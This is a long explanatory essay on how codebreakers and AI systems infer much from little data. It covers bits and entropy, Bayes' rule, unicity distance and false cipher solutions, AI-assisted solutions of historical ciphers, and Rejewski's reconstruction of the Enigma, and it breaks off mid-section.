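# How codebreakers, intelligence analysts and AI systems infer much from very little data

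## What does it mean to learn much from little data?

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the ZIP code, gender and date of birth of the governor of Massachusetts to find him in a set of medical records that carried no names. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) cites the case as the one that made this kind of matching famous. As in older feats of codebreaking and intelligence analysis, a little evidence was enough because the analyst already knew a lot about the world it came from.

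A conclusion drawn from little data rests partly on that data and partly on what the analyst already knew, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion can easily credit the wrong source. Information theory and Bayes' rule help to separate the two. Information theory measures how much evidence a conclusion requires, and Bayes' rule, from probability theory, describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

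### Counting in bits

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so two answers single out one candidate among four, and 33 answers single out one among 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. So 33 questions are enough to identify any living person, if each one halves the remaining candidates. The bureau expects the population to reach nine billion by 2039, which would require 34 questions.

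Picking one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of times one must halve N to reach 1. Background knowledge, meaning everything the analyst knew before seeing the data, shrinks N. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, worked out examples using 2007 populations. Identifying one person among the world's 6.6 billion took 32.6 bits. Knowing that someone lives in Moscow supplies 9.3 of them. ZIP code 90210, in Beverly Hills, had only 21,733 residents, so knowing that someone lives there supplies 18.2 bits and leaves 14.4 to find.

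The same arithmetic explains Sweeney's success. Suppose that the 21,733 residents of a ZIP code as populous as 90210 divide evenly between two genders and over 80 years of birth. Gender then supplies 1 bit and date of birth about 14.8, which together exceed the 14.4 needed to single out one resident. The margin is small, however, so if residents are spread at random over the 58,400 combinations of gender and birth date, about three in ten will share theirs with somebody else.

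Real populations are also less even than this. For unequal possibilities the appropriate measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about an unknown quantity in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Rocher and colleagues object to the popular claim that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth, because it assumes that every combination of facts is equally common. The 33-bit figure is best read as a minimum. In their model, facts with an entropy of 40 bits would correctly identify 99% of the world's people under one distribution, but 45% under another with a heavier tail, where rare combinations make up much more of the total. They forecast that a simple browser fingerprint (the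 technical settings a browser reveals) with an entropy of 41.5 bits would correctly identify about 75% of four billion devices.

### Weighing evidence

A ZIP code rules people out altogether. Most evidence only makes some hypotheses more probable than others, and for this the analyst needs Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how probable each hypothesis is before the analyst sees the new data. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, called this the factor principle and held that nearly all applications of probability to codebreaking depend on it. (Alan Turing wrote the paper during the Second World War, and it remained secret for decades.)

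Turing illustrated the rule by calculating the probability that a man had died of heart failure, using figures he admitted were invented. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds of that cause are 1:4. Two thirds of the men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of those who die of other causes, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8/3. Learning that the man died in bed therefore raises the odds to 2:3, a probability of 40%. Two more facts are that his father died of heart failure (a ratio of 12/5) and that he slept on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). If the three facts are independent of one another under each hypothesis, their ratios multiply to 64, and the odds become 16:1, a probability of 94%.

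In bits, this multiplication becomes addition. Prior odds of 1:4 are two bits below even, the evidence adds six bits because 64 is 2⁶, and the result is four bits above even. Turing's unit was the deciban, about a third of a bit. Real problems could involve thousands of factors, and adding their scores was far easier than multiplying the factors.

Another example in the paper is closer to actual codebreaking. Three messages of an unfamiliar type arrive, and each has V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. Turing put the prior probability that this was a rule of the cipher at one in five million, based on rough guesses. Without a rule, random letters would produce that pair in one message out of 676, and in all three messages about once in 309 million. The third message moves the odds from about 11:1 against the rule to about 60:1 in favour.

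So six letters can overturn a very strong initial doubt, and an error in the guessed prior has a limited effect. If the true prior were ten times smaller, the odds would drop to 6:1, but a fourth message with the same pair would multiply them by 676. Turing saw that the calculation has another weakness because it compares only two hypotheses. The pair might be fixed for one day only, or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. Bayes' rule distributes belief only among the theories that somebody has thought of, so a theory can score highly even when a better one is missing from the list.

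### A toy cipher

Plaintext is a message in readable form, and ciphertext is the same message enciphered. The key is the secret setting that determines how a cipher turns one into the other. In a shift cipher, the sender moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and the key is that number, from 0 to 25. With the key 3, the plaintext CREASES TO becomes FUHDVHV WR.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the fragment in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* to track how a codebreaker's knowledge changes with each letter. He found it by opening a book and putting a pencil down at random, and the pencil landed inside the word "increases". He wrote out all 26 possible decipherments, looked up how often each sequence of letters occurs in English, and divided each frequency by the total. The results are as follows, with Shannon's decimal units converted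 into bits.

| Letters intercepted | Probability of the correct reading | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 0 |

The first letter lowers the probability of the correct reading, since C is not a common letter and E fits the ciphertext equally well. After four letters, the most probable reading is still a false one, PERN (as in "supernatural"), at 63%. The fifth letter extends it to PERNF, which is not English, leaving the correct reading, CREAS.

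Five letters were enough because English has high redundancy, meaning that much of it is predictable from its own patterns. Shannon's simplest example is the u that follows q, which a writer could omit without loss. Twenty-six equally likely letters would carry 4.7 bits each. *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography* (Hellman, 1977) puts the information in English at about 1.5 bits per letter, which leaves a redundancy of 3.2 bits. In a language without redundancy, all 26 decipherments would remain equally plausible however long the message was. Redundancy and the number of keys together determine a cipher's unicity distance, the length of ciphertext at which, on average, only one key still gives a sensible plaintext.

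How predictable a text is also depends on how much of it the reader has already read. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter, and concluded that the benefit of more context levelled off at around 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models, AI systems that learn to predict the next piece of a text. For web pages and encyclopedia articles, the models' uncertainty about each character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the limit of the measurement. Poems were harder to predict, and the models' uncertainty about them seemed to level off.

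A codebreaker can also guess a word or phrase in the plaintext, called a crib. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, cribs usually came from messages that the staff had already solved, according to the centre's own dictionary, which the website Codes and Ciphers reproduces. Suppose that the word TO is probably somewhere in FUHDVHVWR. It can't be the first two letters, because T would need a shift of 12 to become F and O a shift of 6 to become U. Of the eight possible positions, only the last gives the same shift for both letters. That shift is 3, and reversing it in the rest of the ciphertext produces CREASES. Shannon counted this procedure among the most powerful tools for breaking ciphers. A guessed word yields a piece of the key, and the codebreaker can check the guess by trying that piece on the rest of the ciphertext.

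### Three kinds of background knowledge

The toy cipher involves three kinds of background knowledge, which are worth keeping apart: structure, statistics and particular facts.

Structure is how the system works, such as the type of cipher. An analyst who knows only that each letter has some fixed substitute faces 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), about 4 × 10²⁶, or 88.4 bits of uncertainty. An analyst who knows that the cipher is a shift faces 26 keys, or 4.7 bits. Knowing this removes 95% of the uncertainty before the analyst sees any ciphertext. The percentage depends on what the analyst is assumed to know at the start. Somebody who takes the type of cipher for granted will credit the whole solution to the ciphertext.

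Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the cipher system, since its users must expect the enemy to discover it eventually. If the analyst is unsure which type of cipher was used, they can treat the type as part of the key and give each type a probability. Three equally likely types add only 1.6 bits of uncertainty. This method doesn't cover a type that nobody has imagined, and Turing thought probability much less useful for diagnosing an unknown cipher than for finding the keys of a familiar one.

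Statistics describe what is typical of the system's output, such as the letter frequencies in the tables behind Shannon's calculation. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, give the standard example that e makes up 13% of English letters. Particular facts concern this message and this sender, such as a name, a place or the military situation on the day. The two categories can overlap. Diffie and Hellman mention that a letter probably begins "Dear Sir:", which is typical of letters in general and also serves as a crib for a particular letter. The distinction makes little difference to the mathematics, because Hellman treats partial knowledge of a message as additional redundancy, measured in the same bits per letter.

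Shannon argued that only extreme errors in the prior probabilities matter much in practice, because the number of possible messages grows so quickly with length. With somewhat inaccurate letter frequencies, the analyst of a shift cipher would need a few more letters to solve it. A mistake about the cipher's structure is more dangerous when the text is short. An analyst who mistakes another kind of cipher for a shift may well find that one of the 26 decipherments of a three- or four-letter text looks like English.

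### Information and computing power

Diffie and Hellman give the example of the ciphertext XMD, from a cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute. It could stand for "now", "and" or "the", and no computer can decide between them because the ciphertext doesn't contain enough information. With most practical ciphers, the ciphertext does contain enough information to determine both the key and the plaintext, which stay secret only because finding them takes too much computation.

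Shannon showed how much a good method can reduce the work of finding a key. A machine that tried one of the 26! possible keys to a substitution cipher every microsecond would need, on average, about six trillion years to find the right one. (Shannon wrote three trillion because he took 26! at half its true value.) Testing a single key yields very little information, since the answer is almost certainly no. If each test instead eliminated half of the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough.

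Counting letters is a test of the better kind. In a ciphertext of 200 letters, nearly all the common letters will look common and nearly all the rare ones rare. Shannon sorted the alphabet into four frequency groups of 2, 9, 9 and 6 letters, which leaves 2! × 9! × 9! × 6! keys, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. One count therefore supplies about 41 of the 88 bits needed to find the key. Counting works because the analyst can check a guess about part of the key without knowing the rest, so Shannon advised designers to use much of the key to encipher every small piece of a message.

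Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this dependence on computing power into the definition of information. One example is the pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed until one reproduced the string, but an observer with realistic computing power and no seed cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from random digits, even though a short program produced it. No one has proved that such generators exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do. The paper's new measure, epiplexity, counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from the data.

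Computation can also make up for missing data. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without studying any human games. It had the rules and a short learning procedure, and the rules are also short. They determine which moves are good, and AlphaZero found those moves by playing against itself.

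## How much ciphertext is enough to settle what a message says?

If the whole ciphertext is XMD, no amount of computing can settle whether it stands for "now", "and" or "the". A longer message rules out most such readings, and the unicity distance is an estimate of how long a message must be to leave only one. The unicity distance also helps in judging whether someone who claims to have solved an old cipher has found the message or invented it.

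### Counting the spurious keys

A spurious key is a wrong key that still turns the ciphertext into sensible text. In *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening estimates how many spurious keys to expect, using a short argument that goes back to Hellman. There are 26^N possible strings of N letters, or about 2^(4.7N). If English carries 1.5 bits per letter, only about 2^(1.5N) of those strings are sensible English, a fraction of 2^(−3.2N). The 3.2 is the redundancy of English, D.

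Suppose that an analyst tries every key on N letters of ciphertext, and that each wrong key produces what amounts to a random string. Each wrong key then has a chance of 2^(−ND) of producing sensible English by luck. If the uncertainty about the key is H(K) bits, there are 2^H(K) equally likely keys to try, so

expected spurious keys ≈ 2^(H(K) − ND)

This number falls to one when ND equals H(K), which gives the unicity distance:

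U = H(K) / D

The analyst lacks H(K) bits of information about the key, and each letter of ciphertext supplies D of them.

A substitution cipher has 88.4 bits of key. Dividing by 3.2, the redundancy of English in bits per letter, shows that about 28 letters of ciphertext should be enough to settle the message. Each extra letter divides the expected number of wrong keys that still produce plausible text by about nine, so a few more letters can reduce many possible solutions to one.

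| Letters of ciphertext | Expected spurious keys |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 22 million |
| 25 | 340 |
| 28 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.005 |
| 40 | about 10⁻¹² |

The estimate fits experience fairly well. Shannon reported that a substitution cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always has a unique solution, while it is usually easy to find several solutions for one of 20 letters.

Some textbooks give 25 letters instead of 28 because they take English to be about 75% redundant, or 3.5 bits of redundancy per letter, rather than the 68% used above. The key is the same 88.4 bits. Both redundancy values are defensible. In *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, Lin cites Shannon's guessing experiments, in which people who had seen the previous 100 letters had only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one. That gives a unicity distance of 22 to 26 letters.

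For the shift cipher, the formula gives 4.7 / 3.2, or about 1.5 letters, which is far too low, since Shannon's fragment, CREASES TO, took five letters to solve. The 3.2 bits are an average over long texts, where earlier letters make each new one easier to predict. The first letter of a fragment, with nothing before it, supplies only about half a bit. Shannon's own estimate for the shift cipher starts from that half bit and is much closer, leaving 0.5 bits of uncertainty after four letters, compared with 0.9 in the worked example. The shortfall in the early letters matters much less for a substitution cipher, because its key takes 88 bits to determine.

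No amount of ciphertext is enough to settle what a one-time pad message says. The sender shifts every letter by its own random amount and never uses those amounts again. Each letter adds 4.7 bits of key, but the redundancy of the language gives the analyst only 3.2 bits to work with, so uncertainty about the key grows as the message gets longer. Any text of the same length as the ciphertext is its decipherment under some key, so Pommerening treats the unicity distance as infinite.

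### Keys, messages and effort

The formula counts keys, although an analyst may only want the message. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, and rearranging their substitutes gives at least 8! = 40,320 keys that all produce the same plaintext. Hellman warned that counting keys can therefore make a cipher look more secure than it is.

Lin measured how large the difference can be when the attacker knows that a message is a passage from one of six English novels. A substitution cipher hides the letters but preserves the pattern of repetitions, so EYE and DID could produce the same ciphertext while EYE and TOO could not. A passage is identifiable if no other passage in the six books has the same pattern. Of the 2.8 million distinct 18-letter passages, 99.2% were identifiable. The classical estimate of the length needed is 28 letters.

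Part of that saving came from background knowledge. Picking one passage out of 2.8 million takes only 21.4 bits, and an attacker who knew only that the message was in English would face far more candidates. Artificial passages that Lin generated from tables of common letter sequences became identifiable at about the same length, but only because Lin kept the number of candidates the same.

The formula also leaves out computing effort. Shannon described how isolating the one correct key takes a great deal of work just past the unicity distance, and less as more ciphertext arrives. Letter counts reveal a lot about a text of 200 letters, but in a text of 30 most of them are too small to be reliable, even though 30 letters are enough to determine the answer.

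A sender can also lengthen the unicity distance by making the message less predictable. Shannon suggested deleting the vowels before enciphering it. A reader could still understand most of the text, but its redundancy would fall by a factor of perhaps three or four, so the analyst would need three or four times as much ciphertext.

### Two messages that were almost too short

In *New records for Playfair solutions*, Bean and Helm worked on messages close to the unicity distance. The Playfair cipher replaces letters two at a time according to their positions in a 5 × 5 square, and the arrangement of letters in the square is the key. A 1977 estimate puts the cipher's unicity distance in English at 22.69 letters. Klaus Schmeh, who writes about historical ciphers, had set a series of ever shorter Playfair challenges, and solvers had broken those of 50, 40, 30, 28 and 26 letters. Bean and Helm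 tackled the remaining two, of 24 and 22 letters.

Bean and Helm's programs scored about 4 billion candidate readings of the 24-letter message and 1.8 billion of the 22-letter one by how closely they resembled English. Among the best were WE ARE CREATING A BOLD PILOT and WOULD EVERYONE CARE FOR IT, which are sensible English but wrong. They sent the million highest-scoring readings of each message to Schmeh, who knew the answers. He replied that their largest language model had ranked the correct reading of the longer message in its top 2,000 and that of the shorter one in its top 5,000. He added that both messages might be relevant for a spy. After a long search by hand, Bean and Helm picked out FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE and MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT.

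Choosing one reading out of 2,000 takes 11 bits of information, and choosing one out of 5,000 takes 12.3. The ciphertext and the statistics of English left up to that many bits undecided, and the hint about spies helped to settle the rest. The hint was a particular fact about the sender, and a wartime codebreaker would often have had such a fact from the start.

The 24-letter message was longer than the estimated unicity distance, but that estimate is for ordinary English. Schmeh's messages left out "the", as a telegram might, which made them less predictable. Bean and Helm think the message would have scored very highly with "the" restored, as "Find the dead drops below the bridge". The 26-letter challenge was a stock phrase, WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS, and both of their word-based models ranked it first.

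### Counting the solver's freedom

Shannon used the unicity distance to judge disputed solutions. If a proposed key solves considerably more text than that, the solution is trustworthy. If it solves about that much or less, the solution is highly suspicious, because the analyst may have read a message into the cryptogram. His examples included the ciphers that some readers claimed to have found in Shakespeare's works and took as evidence that Francis Bacon was the real author.

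A fair test has to count everything that the solver was free to choose. Shannon treated an unknown type of cipher as part of the key, and one can extend this to the choice of which text to decipher, where to begin, which letters to skip and which errors to correct. A choice among m equally acceptable options adds log₂ m bits. If such choices add up to F bits, then

expected false solutions ≈ 2^(H(K) + F − ND)

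A cryptogram long enough to have only one solution can become ambiguous if the solver is allowed to correct supposed errors. A substitution cryptogram of 40 letters supplies 128 bits, almost 40 more than the key requires. But suppose the solver may treat any five letters as the sender's mistakes and replace them. There are 658,008 ways to choose the five places and 25⁵ ways to fill them, which together come to 42.5 bits. This exceeds the surplus, so the solver can expect to find several false readings.

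The American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman examined the supposed Shakespeare ciphers in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). They required that a solution make sense as language. They also required its rules to be unambiguous, so that another person applying them would reach the same text, and such rules keep F small.

For a cipher that shuffles letters within blocks of d, Shannon's estimate of the unicity distance is about 1.7 × d × log₁₀(d/e) letters, where e is about 2.718. A decoder who treats a whole passage as an anagram has a single block of d letters. Once d is above ten or so, the unicity distance is greater than d, so the passage is too short to have only one sensible solution. A longer passage makes this worse because it has more sensible rearrangements.

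The Bible code gave its decoders even more freedom. In *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, Láng traces it to a 1994 paper by Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg. They removed the spaces from the Hebrew text of Genesis and looked for letters at equal intervals that spelled the names of rabbis who lived long after it was written. Every third letter of GENERALIZATION, starting with the N, spells NAZI in the same way. The journalist Michael Drosnin popularised the method and claimed to have used it to predict the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin.

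Such discoveries are easy to make, as a rough calculation shows. The first five books of the Bible contain about 300,000 Hebrew letters. Allowing any starting point, any interval and both directions, there are about 3 × 10¹⁰ ways to pick four evenly spaced letters. If the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet were equally common, a given four-letter name would appear more than 100,000 times by chance. Drosnin found the four letters of "Obama" and then searched the surrounding text for related words, which gave him many more choices.

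The 1994 paper was more careful than this, because it tested statistically whether the rabbis' names lay unusually close to their dates of birth or death. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1999) argued that the result reflected choices made in designing the experiment. A rabbi may have several names and titles, with several spellings, and someone had to choose which to include. With similar freedom to choose, the critics drew up a list of names that did well on the test in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

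Drosnin had said he would take the criticism seriously if somebody found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. McKay and others found Abraham Lincoln, Indira Gandhi and Leon Trotsky there, with the word "hammer" near Trotsky's name. Láng points out that this is harder to do in English than in Hebrew, because Hebrew writing leaves out most vowels and its words are shorter.

### Which ciphers allow a firm answer

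Láng classifies ciphers by how easily other people can confirm or refute a proposed solution. The table sets out the main types.

| Type of cipher | How somebody else can check a solution | Where the solver has freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed substitutes for letters | Apply the key to another part of the text | Irregular spelling and writers' errors |
| Several signs for each common letter | Do the same, if the text is long compared with the number of signs | Signs that occur only once or twice |
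| Rearranged letters | Confirm that the rule accounts for every letter | Any letters that the rule ignores |
| Numbers that refer to words in a book | Count the words in the same edition | Choice of book, edition and way of counting |
| Signs that stand for whole words or ideas | See whether the meanings fit the rest of the text and its history | The meaning of every sign |

The Zodiac killer, who sent ciphers to American newspapers, used the second type, known as a homophonic cipher. One early solution covered only the first half of a 340-character message and needed nearly 100 different signs for about 170 characters. Other codebreakers rejected it. A hundred signs that can each stand for any of 26 letters make a key of 470 bits and give a unicity distance of about 147 letters, so the solution was in Shannon's suspicious range. David Oranchak and two colleagues presented a solution to the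 whole message in 2020, which others reproduced and the FBI confirmed.

If signs can stand for whole words, a solver can make almost any text fit. Láng imagines a theory in which every sign stands for a noun and there is no grammar. Such a theory would be nearly impossible to refute, and someone else could read the same text as a list of demons.

Book ciphers are a special case because the solution depends on exact counting. The Beale papers, published in the 1880s, contain three lists of numbers that supposedly lead to buried treasure. According to the story, James B. Ward deciphered the second list by numbering the words of the Declaration of Independence and taking their first letters. When modern researchers tried this, they got a much less readable text than the published one. To get Ward's version, a decoder must use the same variant of the Declaration as Beale and repeat his counting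 mistakes exactly. The text of the solution isn't in doubt, but the story of how Ward found it is. Láng suggests that this was easy for Ward because he had written the cipher himself.

### The Cyphral Distich

The Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart ended his book *Logopandecteision* (1653) with the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers each. It appeared as an open problem in the journal *Notes and Queries* in 1899 and later on a list of the top 50 unsolved ciphers. According to Jaff's *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 solved it in 44 minutes in August 2026. Jaff had asked the model to choose an unsolved cipher but to avoid any that could support many plausible answers.

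Earlier solvers had mostly treated the numbers as substitutes for letters. The model identified two clues: the cipher comes straight after 32 numbered petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations, and he draws attention to the number 32. An accompanying poem promises honest readers their "own heart's wishes", and many of the petitions end with a wish or desire. The first number in a line counts words in the first petition, the second number counts words in the second petition, and so on, and the first letter of each word reached spells out the message. The opening numbers lead to the 5th word of the first petition, the 3rd of the second, the 27th of the third and the 38th of the fourth, whose initials spell O GOD. The full result is a rhyming couplet. Its first line is O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND, and the second, which ends in LAND, asks God to make Charles the country's supreme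 ruler.

The only adjustment necessary was to count the Latin phrase "hinc inde" in one petition as a single word; otherwise, that position is off by one.

At 3.2 bits per letter, the 64 letters supply about 205 bits of redundancy. Once the rule and the book are fixed, there is no further key, so the solver could only choose the rule and make the adjustment. A program that tested a million rules per second for 44 minutes would test 2.6 billion, or 31 bits. Moving any one of the 64 positions by one word in either direction adds another 7 bits. That leaves more than 165 bits, so the chance of a false solution is negligible. Even if the solver could have moved every position by one word, that would have added 101 bits instead of 7, leaving about 70. This calculation excludes the rhyme and the royalist sentiment, which fit what Urquhart promised and believed.

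The model then applied a similar rule to a longer cryptogram by Urquhart, the Cyphral Octastich in *The Jewel* (1652). This one has 285 numbers, and the book has 284 numbered pages. Each number counts words on the corresponding page, and the initials spell an eight-line prayer for Charles II followed by "Amen, so be it". The fit is less tidy:

- The fifth line contains nine letters, CONERTHTO, that Jaff and the model could not read.
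- From position 159 onwards, each number refers to the page before the expected one.
- The word IRISH comes out as IRSH.
- In 44 places, the count is off by one to three words, which the model attributed to features of the transcription such as hyphenated words.

These adjustments allow little freedom compared with the length of the text. Choosing 44 positions out of 275 and moving each by up to three words in either direction accounts for about 285 bits, and the page shift for about 9 more. The 276 readable letters supply about 880 bits. In 231 places, the number also leads exactly to the first word on the page that begins with the required letter, a regularity that has nothing to do with English. An encipherer looking for a suitable word would naturally take the first one, whereas a mistaken rule would be unlikely to produce this pattern so often.

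The solution also led to a dispute over the printed copies. Readers of the blog Schneier on Security (2026) discussed a report that the British Library's copy of *Logopandecteision* doesn't contain the Distich, which seemed to undermine the discovery, since Jaff's source was an edition from 1834. One reader replied that a 1653 copy at the National Library of Scotland is recorded as containing it, so copies of the book differ. The same reader compared part of the Octastich with scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and found the same unreadable CONERTHTO. The page numbers in the Glasgow copy are continuous, so a misnumbered page cannot explain the shift.

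In November 2026, Oranchak checked both solutions and wrote that they appear to be correct. But he had traced the Distich no further back than 1834 and the Octastich no further than a 1983 edition, and he asked for help finding earlier copies. The redundancy shows that whoever wrote the numbers was counting words in Urquhart's petitions, but it doesn't show when they were written, which could have been long after 1653.

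### A letter to one of Napoleon's generals

In March 1809, Napoleon ordered his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send General Marmont, whose army was isolated in Dalmatia, an enciphered letter describing the positions of the French and allied armies. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra deciphered a letter that fits this order. Church, an engineer with no experience of codebreaking, took up the problem after seeing that the model had broken an Enigma message from 1941.

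The only source was a low-resolution image of the letter from a 1969 French military journal. The letter opens with a line in plain French, followed by 24 rows of cipher with 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Common letters of the alphabet have several signs each, which defeats simple frequency counts. The historian Daniel Tant had already published the values of 33 of the 155 kinds, which make up 435 of the 1,300 signs, or a third of the text.

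The model spent about six hours on the rest. It first transcribed the signs and grouped variants among the 175 shapes it had distinguished. It then kept Tant's values fixed and searched for the remaining letters by repeatedly changing the key. It scored each result by how common its sequences of three to five letters are in French, using samples from Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont's memoirs. Some signs kept spoiling otherwise good French, and 29 of them turned out to stand for whole words, such as *vous* and *général*. The model accepted a new value only if it worked everywhere the sign occurred.

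The letter is long enough to determine even such a complicated key. Suppose each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 10,000 letters and words. Without Tant's help, the key would then contain about 2,060 bits. If French is about as redundant as English, 1,300 letters supply about 4,160 bits. This supports Church's statement in Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* that an incorrect key had essentially no chance of producing coherent and historically consistent text. But the argument applies to the letter as a whole. A sign that occurs only once or twice has little context to fix its value, so an individual name or number could still be wrong.

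Surviving correspondence between Napoleon and Eugène provides a separate check. It lists the same armies in the same order as the deciphered text, with similar troop numbers, according to Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026). A solver relying on letter statistics could arrive at fluent but false French, but wouldn't get that list from the statistics alone. The agreement is strong evidence as long as the correspondence didn't guide the model's choices, particularly for rare signs.

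The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that Church also asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, to verify the reading. Tomokiyo said in October 2026 that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. He expects some of the others to remain unsolved for years, because there is less relevant data to work with.

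## How were cipher machines reconstructed by people who had never seen them?

A codebreaker who knows how a cipher works only has to find the key. When the German army began to encipher its radio messages by machine in 1928, its opponents first had to find out how the machine worked. Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, inferred the wiring of the army's Enigma machine around the end of 1932. Nine years later, British codebreakers inferred the wheel structure of the Lorenz machine, which enciphered teleprinter messages. The British had never seen a Lorenz machine, and Rejewski had seen only a commercial Enigma with different wiring.

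### The Enigma machine

An Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 lamps in place of the type. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, current from a pressed key first passes through a plugboard, where cables swap some pairs of letters, and then through three rotors. Each rotor is a disc with 26 contacts on either side and irregular wiring between them, so current that enters at one letter usually leaves at another. A reflector then sends the current back through the rotors and plugboard by a different route to light a lamp. Every key press turns the right-hand rotor by one place, which changes the route, so pressing O repeatedly might light Q, M, P and W in turn. The other two rotors move much less often.

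The reflector makes the machine swap the 26 letters in 13 pairs at each position. If pressing O lights Q, then pressing Q at the same position lights O, so the receiver can decipher a message by typing the ciphertext into a machine with the same settings.

In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski counts 26! ways to wire a rotor and 7.9 trillion ways to wire a reflector. Specifying the wiring of three rotors and a reflector takes 308 bits. The Germans also regularly changed the machine's settings. The rotors had 105,456 possible combinations of order and position, and six plugboard cables could be connected in about 100 billion ways. The Germans believed that even an enemy with a captured machine could not read their messages without the settings.

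### Three letters sent twice

If every message on a given day had started from the same rotor position, all the first letters would have shared one substitution, all the second letters another, and so on. With enough messages, a codebreaker could have solved each substitution separately. Each operator therefore chose three letters, the message key, as the starting position for his message. He enciphered the key at a position that everyone used that day and put the result at the front of the message. He enciphered it twice, in case poor radio reception garbled one copy.

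A to F are the six substitutions that produced these opening letters. A and D enciphered the same letter, three places apart. If a message has d as its first letter and v as its fourth, then some unknown letter became d under A and v under D. Since A works in swaps, it also turns d back into the unknown letter, which D then turns into v. The codebreaker therefore knows that applying A and then D turns d into v, without knowing the letter in between.

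Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three message openings as an example:

dmq vbn, von puy, puc fmq

The first and fourth letters show that d becomes v, v becomes p, and p becomes f, which makes the chain dvpf. Further messages extend the chain until it returns to d, and other letters form chains of their own. The complete result for AD is

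(dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)

Each letter becomes the next one in its bracket, and the last becomes the first. The second and fifth letters of the openings give BE in the same way, and the third and sixth give CF. About 60 to 80 messages from one day were enough.

The plugboard changes which letters appear where in these cycles but not the cycles' lengths, because it only relabels letters on their way in and out of the rotors. If a cable joined d and e, then d and e would trade places in the brackets above, and both cycles would still have ten letters. The lengths depend only on the rotors and the reflector, so they are the same for all 100 billion plugboard combinations. The Poles later catalogued the rotor settings by cycle length and used the catalogue to look up the daily keys.

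### From cycles to wiring

Rejewski next had to separate A from D. He proved that when two substitutions consist entirely of swaps, the cycles of their product come in pairs of equal length. If A swaps two letters, they are in opposite cycles of one of these pairs. In the example, a and s are alone in their cycles, so A must swap them. The two ten-letter cycles can line up in ten ways and the two-letter cycles in two, which leaves 20 possibilities for A. The same reasoning leaves 27 for B and 13 for C, so there are 7,020 combinations of the three.

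To choose among them, Rejewski guessed that lazy operators would pick message keys such as aaa. Since A swaps a and s, the enciphered form of aaa must begin with s. Three openings in his example do:

- sug smf cannot be aaa, because u is in a nine-letter cycle of BE and a is in a three-letter one.
- sjm spo fails for the same reason, because j is also in a nine-letter cycle.
- syx scw fits in all three places.

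Accepting the last one cut the 7,020 combinations to 180. It also turned many of the other openings into repeated letters such as bbb and ccc, which confirmed the guess.

Rejewski now knew all six substitutions and could write an equation for each. Let S be the plugboard, N the right-hand rotor, and P a shift of one place along the alphabet, which represents the rotor's turning. The rest of the machine usually stays still for six letters, so a single unknown, Q, can stand for the other two rotors and the reflector. Leaving out the wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, the first equation is

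A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹

The other five have P², P³ and so on in place of P. The omitted entry wiring was a fourth unknown. The four unknowns total about 256 bits, and six sets of 13 swaps can supply at most 257, so a single day's messages could contain barely enough information to determine them. More days would have helped, but Rejewski had no practical way to solve for all the unknowns at once.

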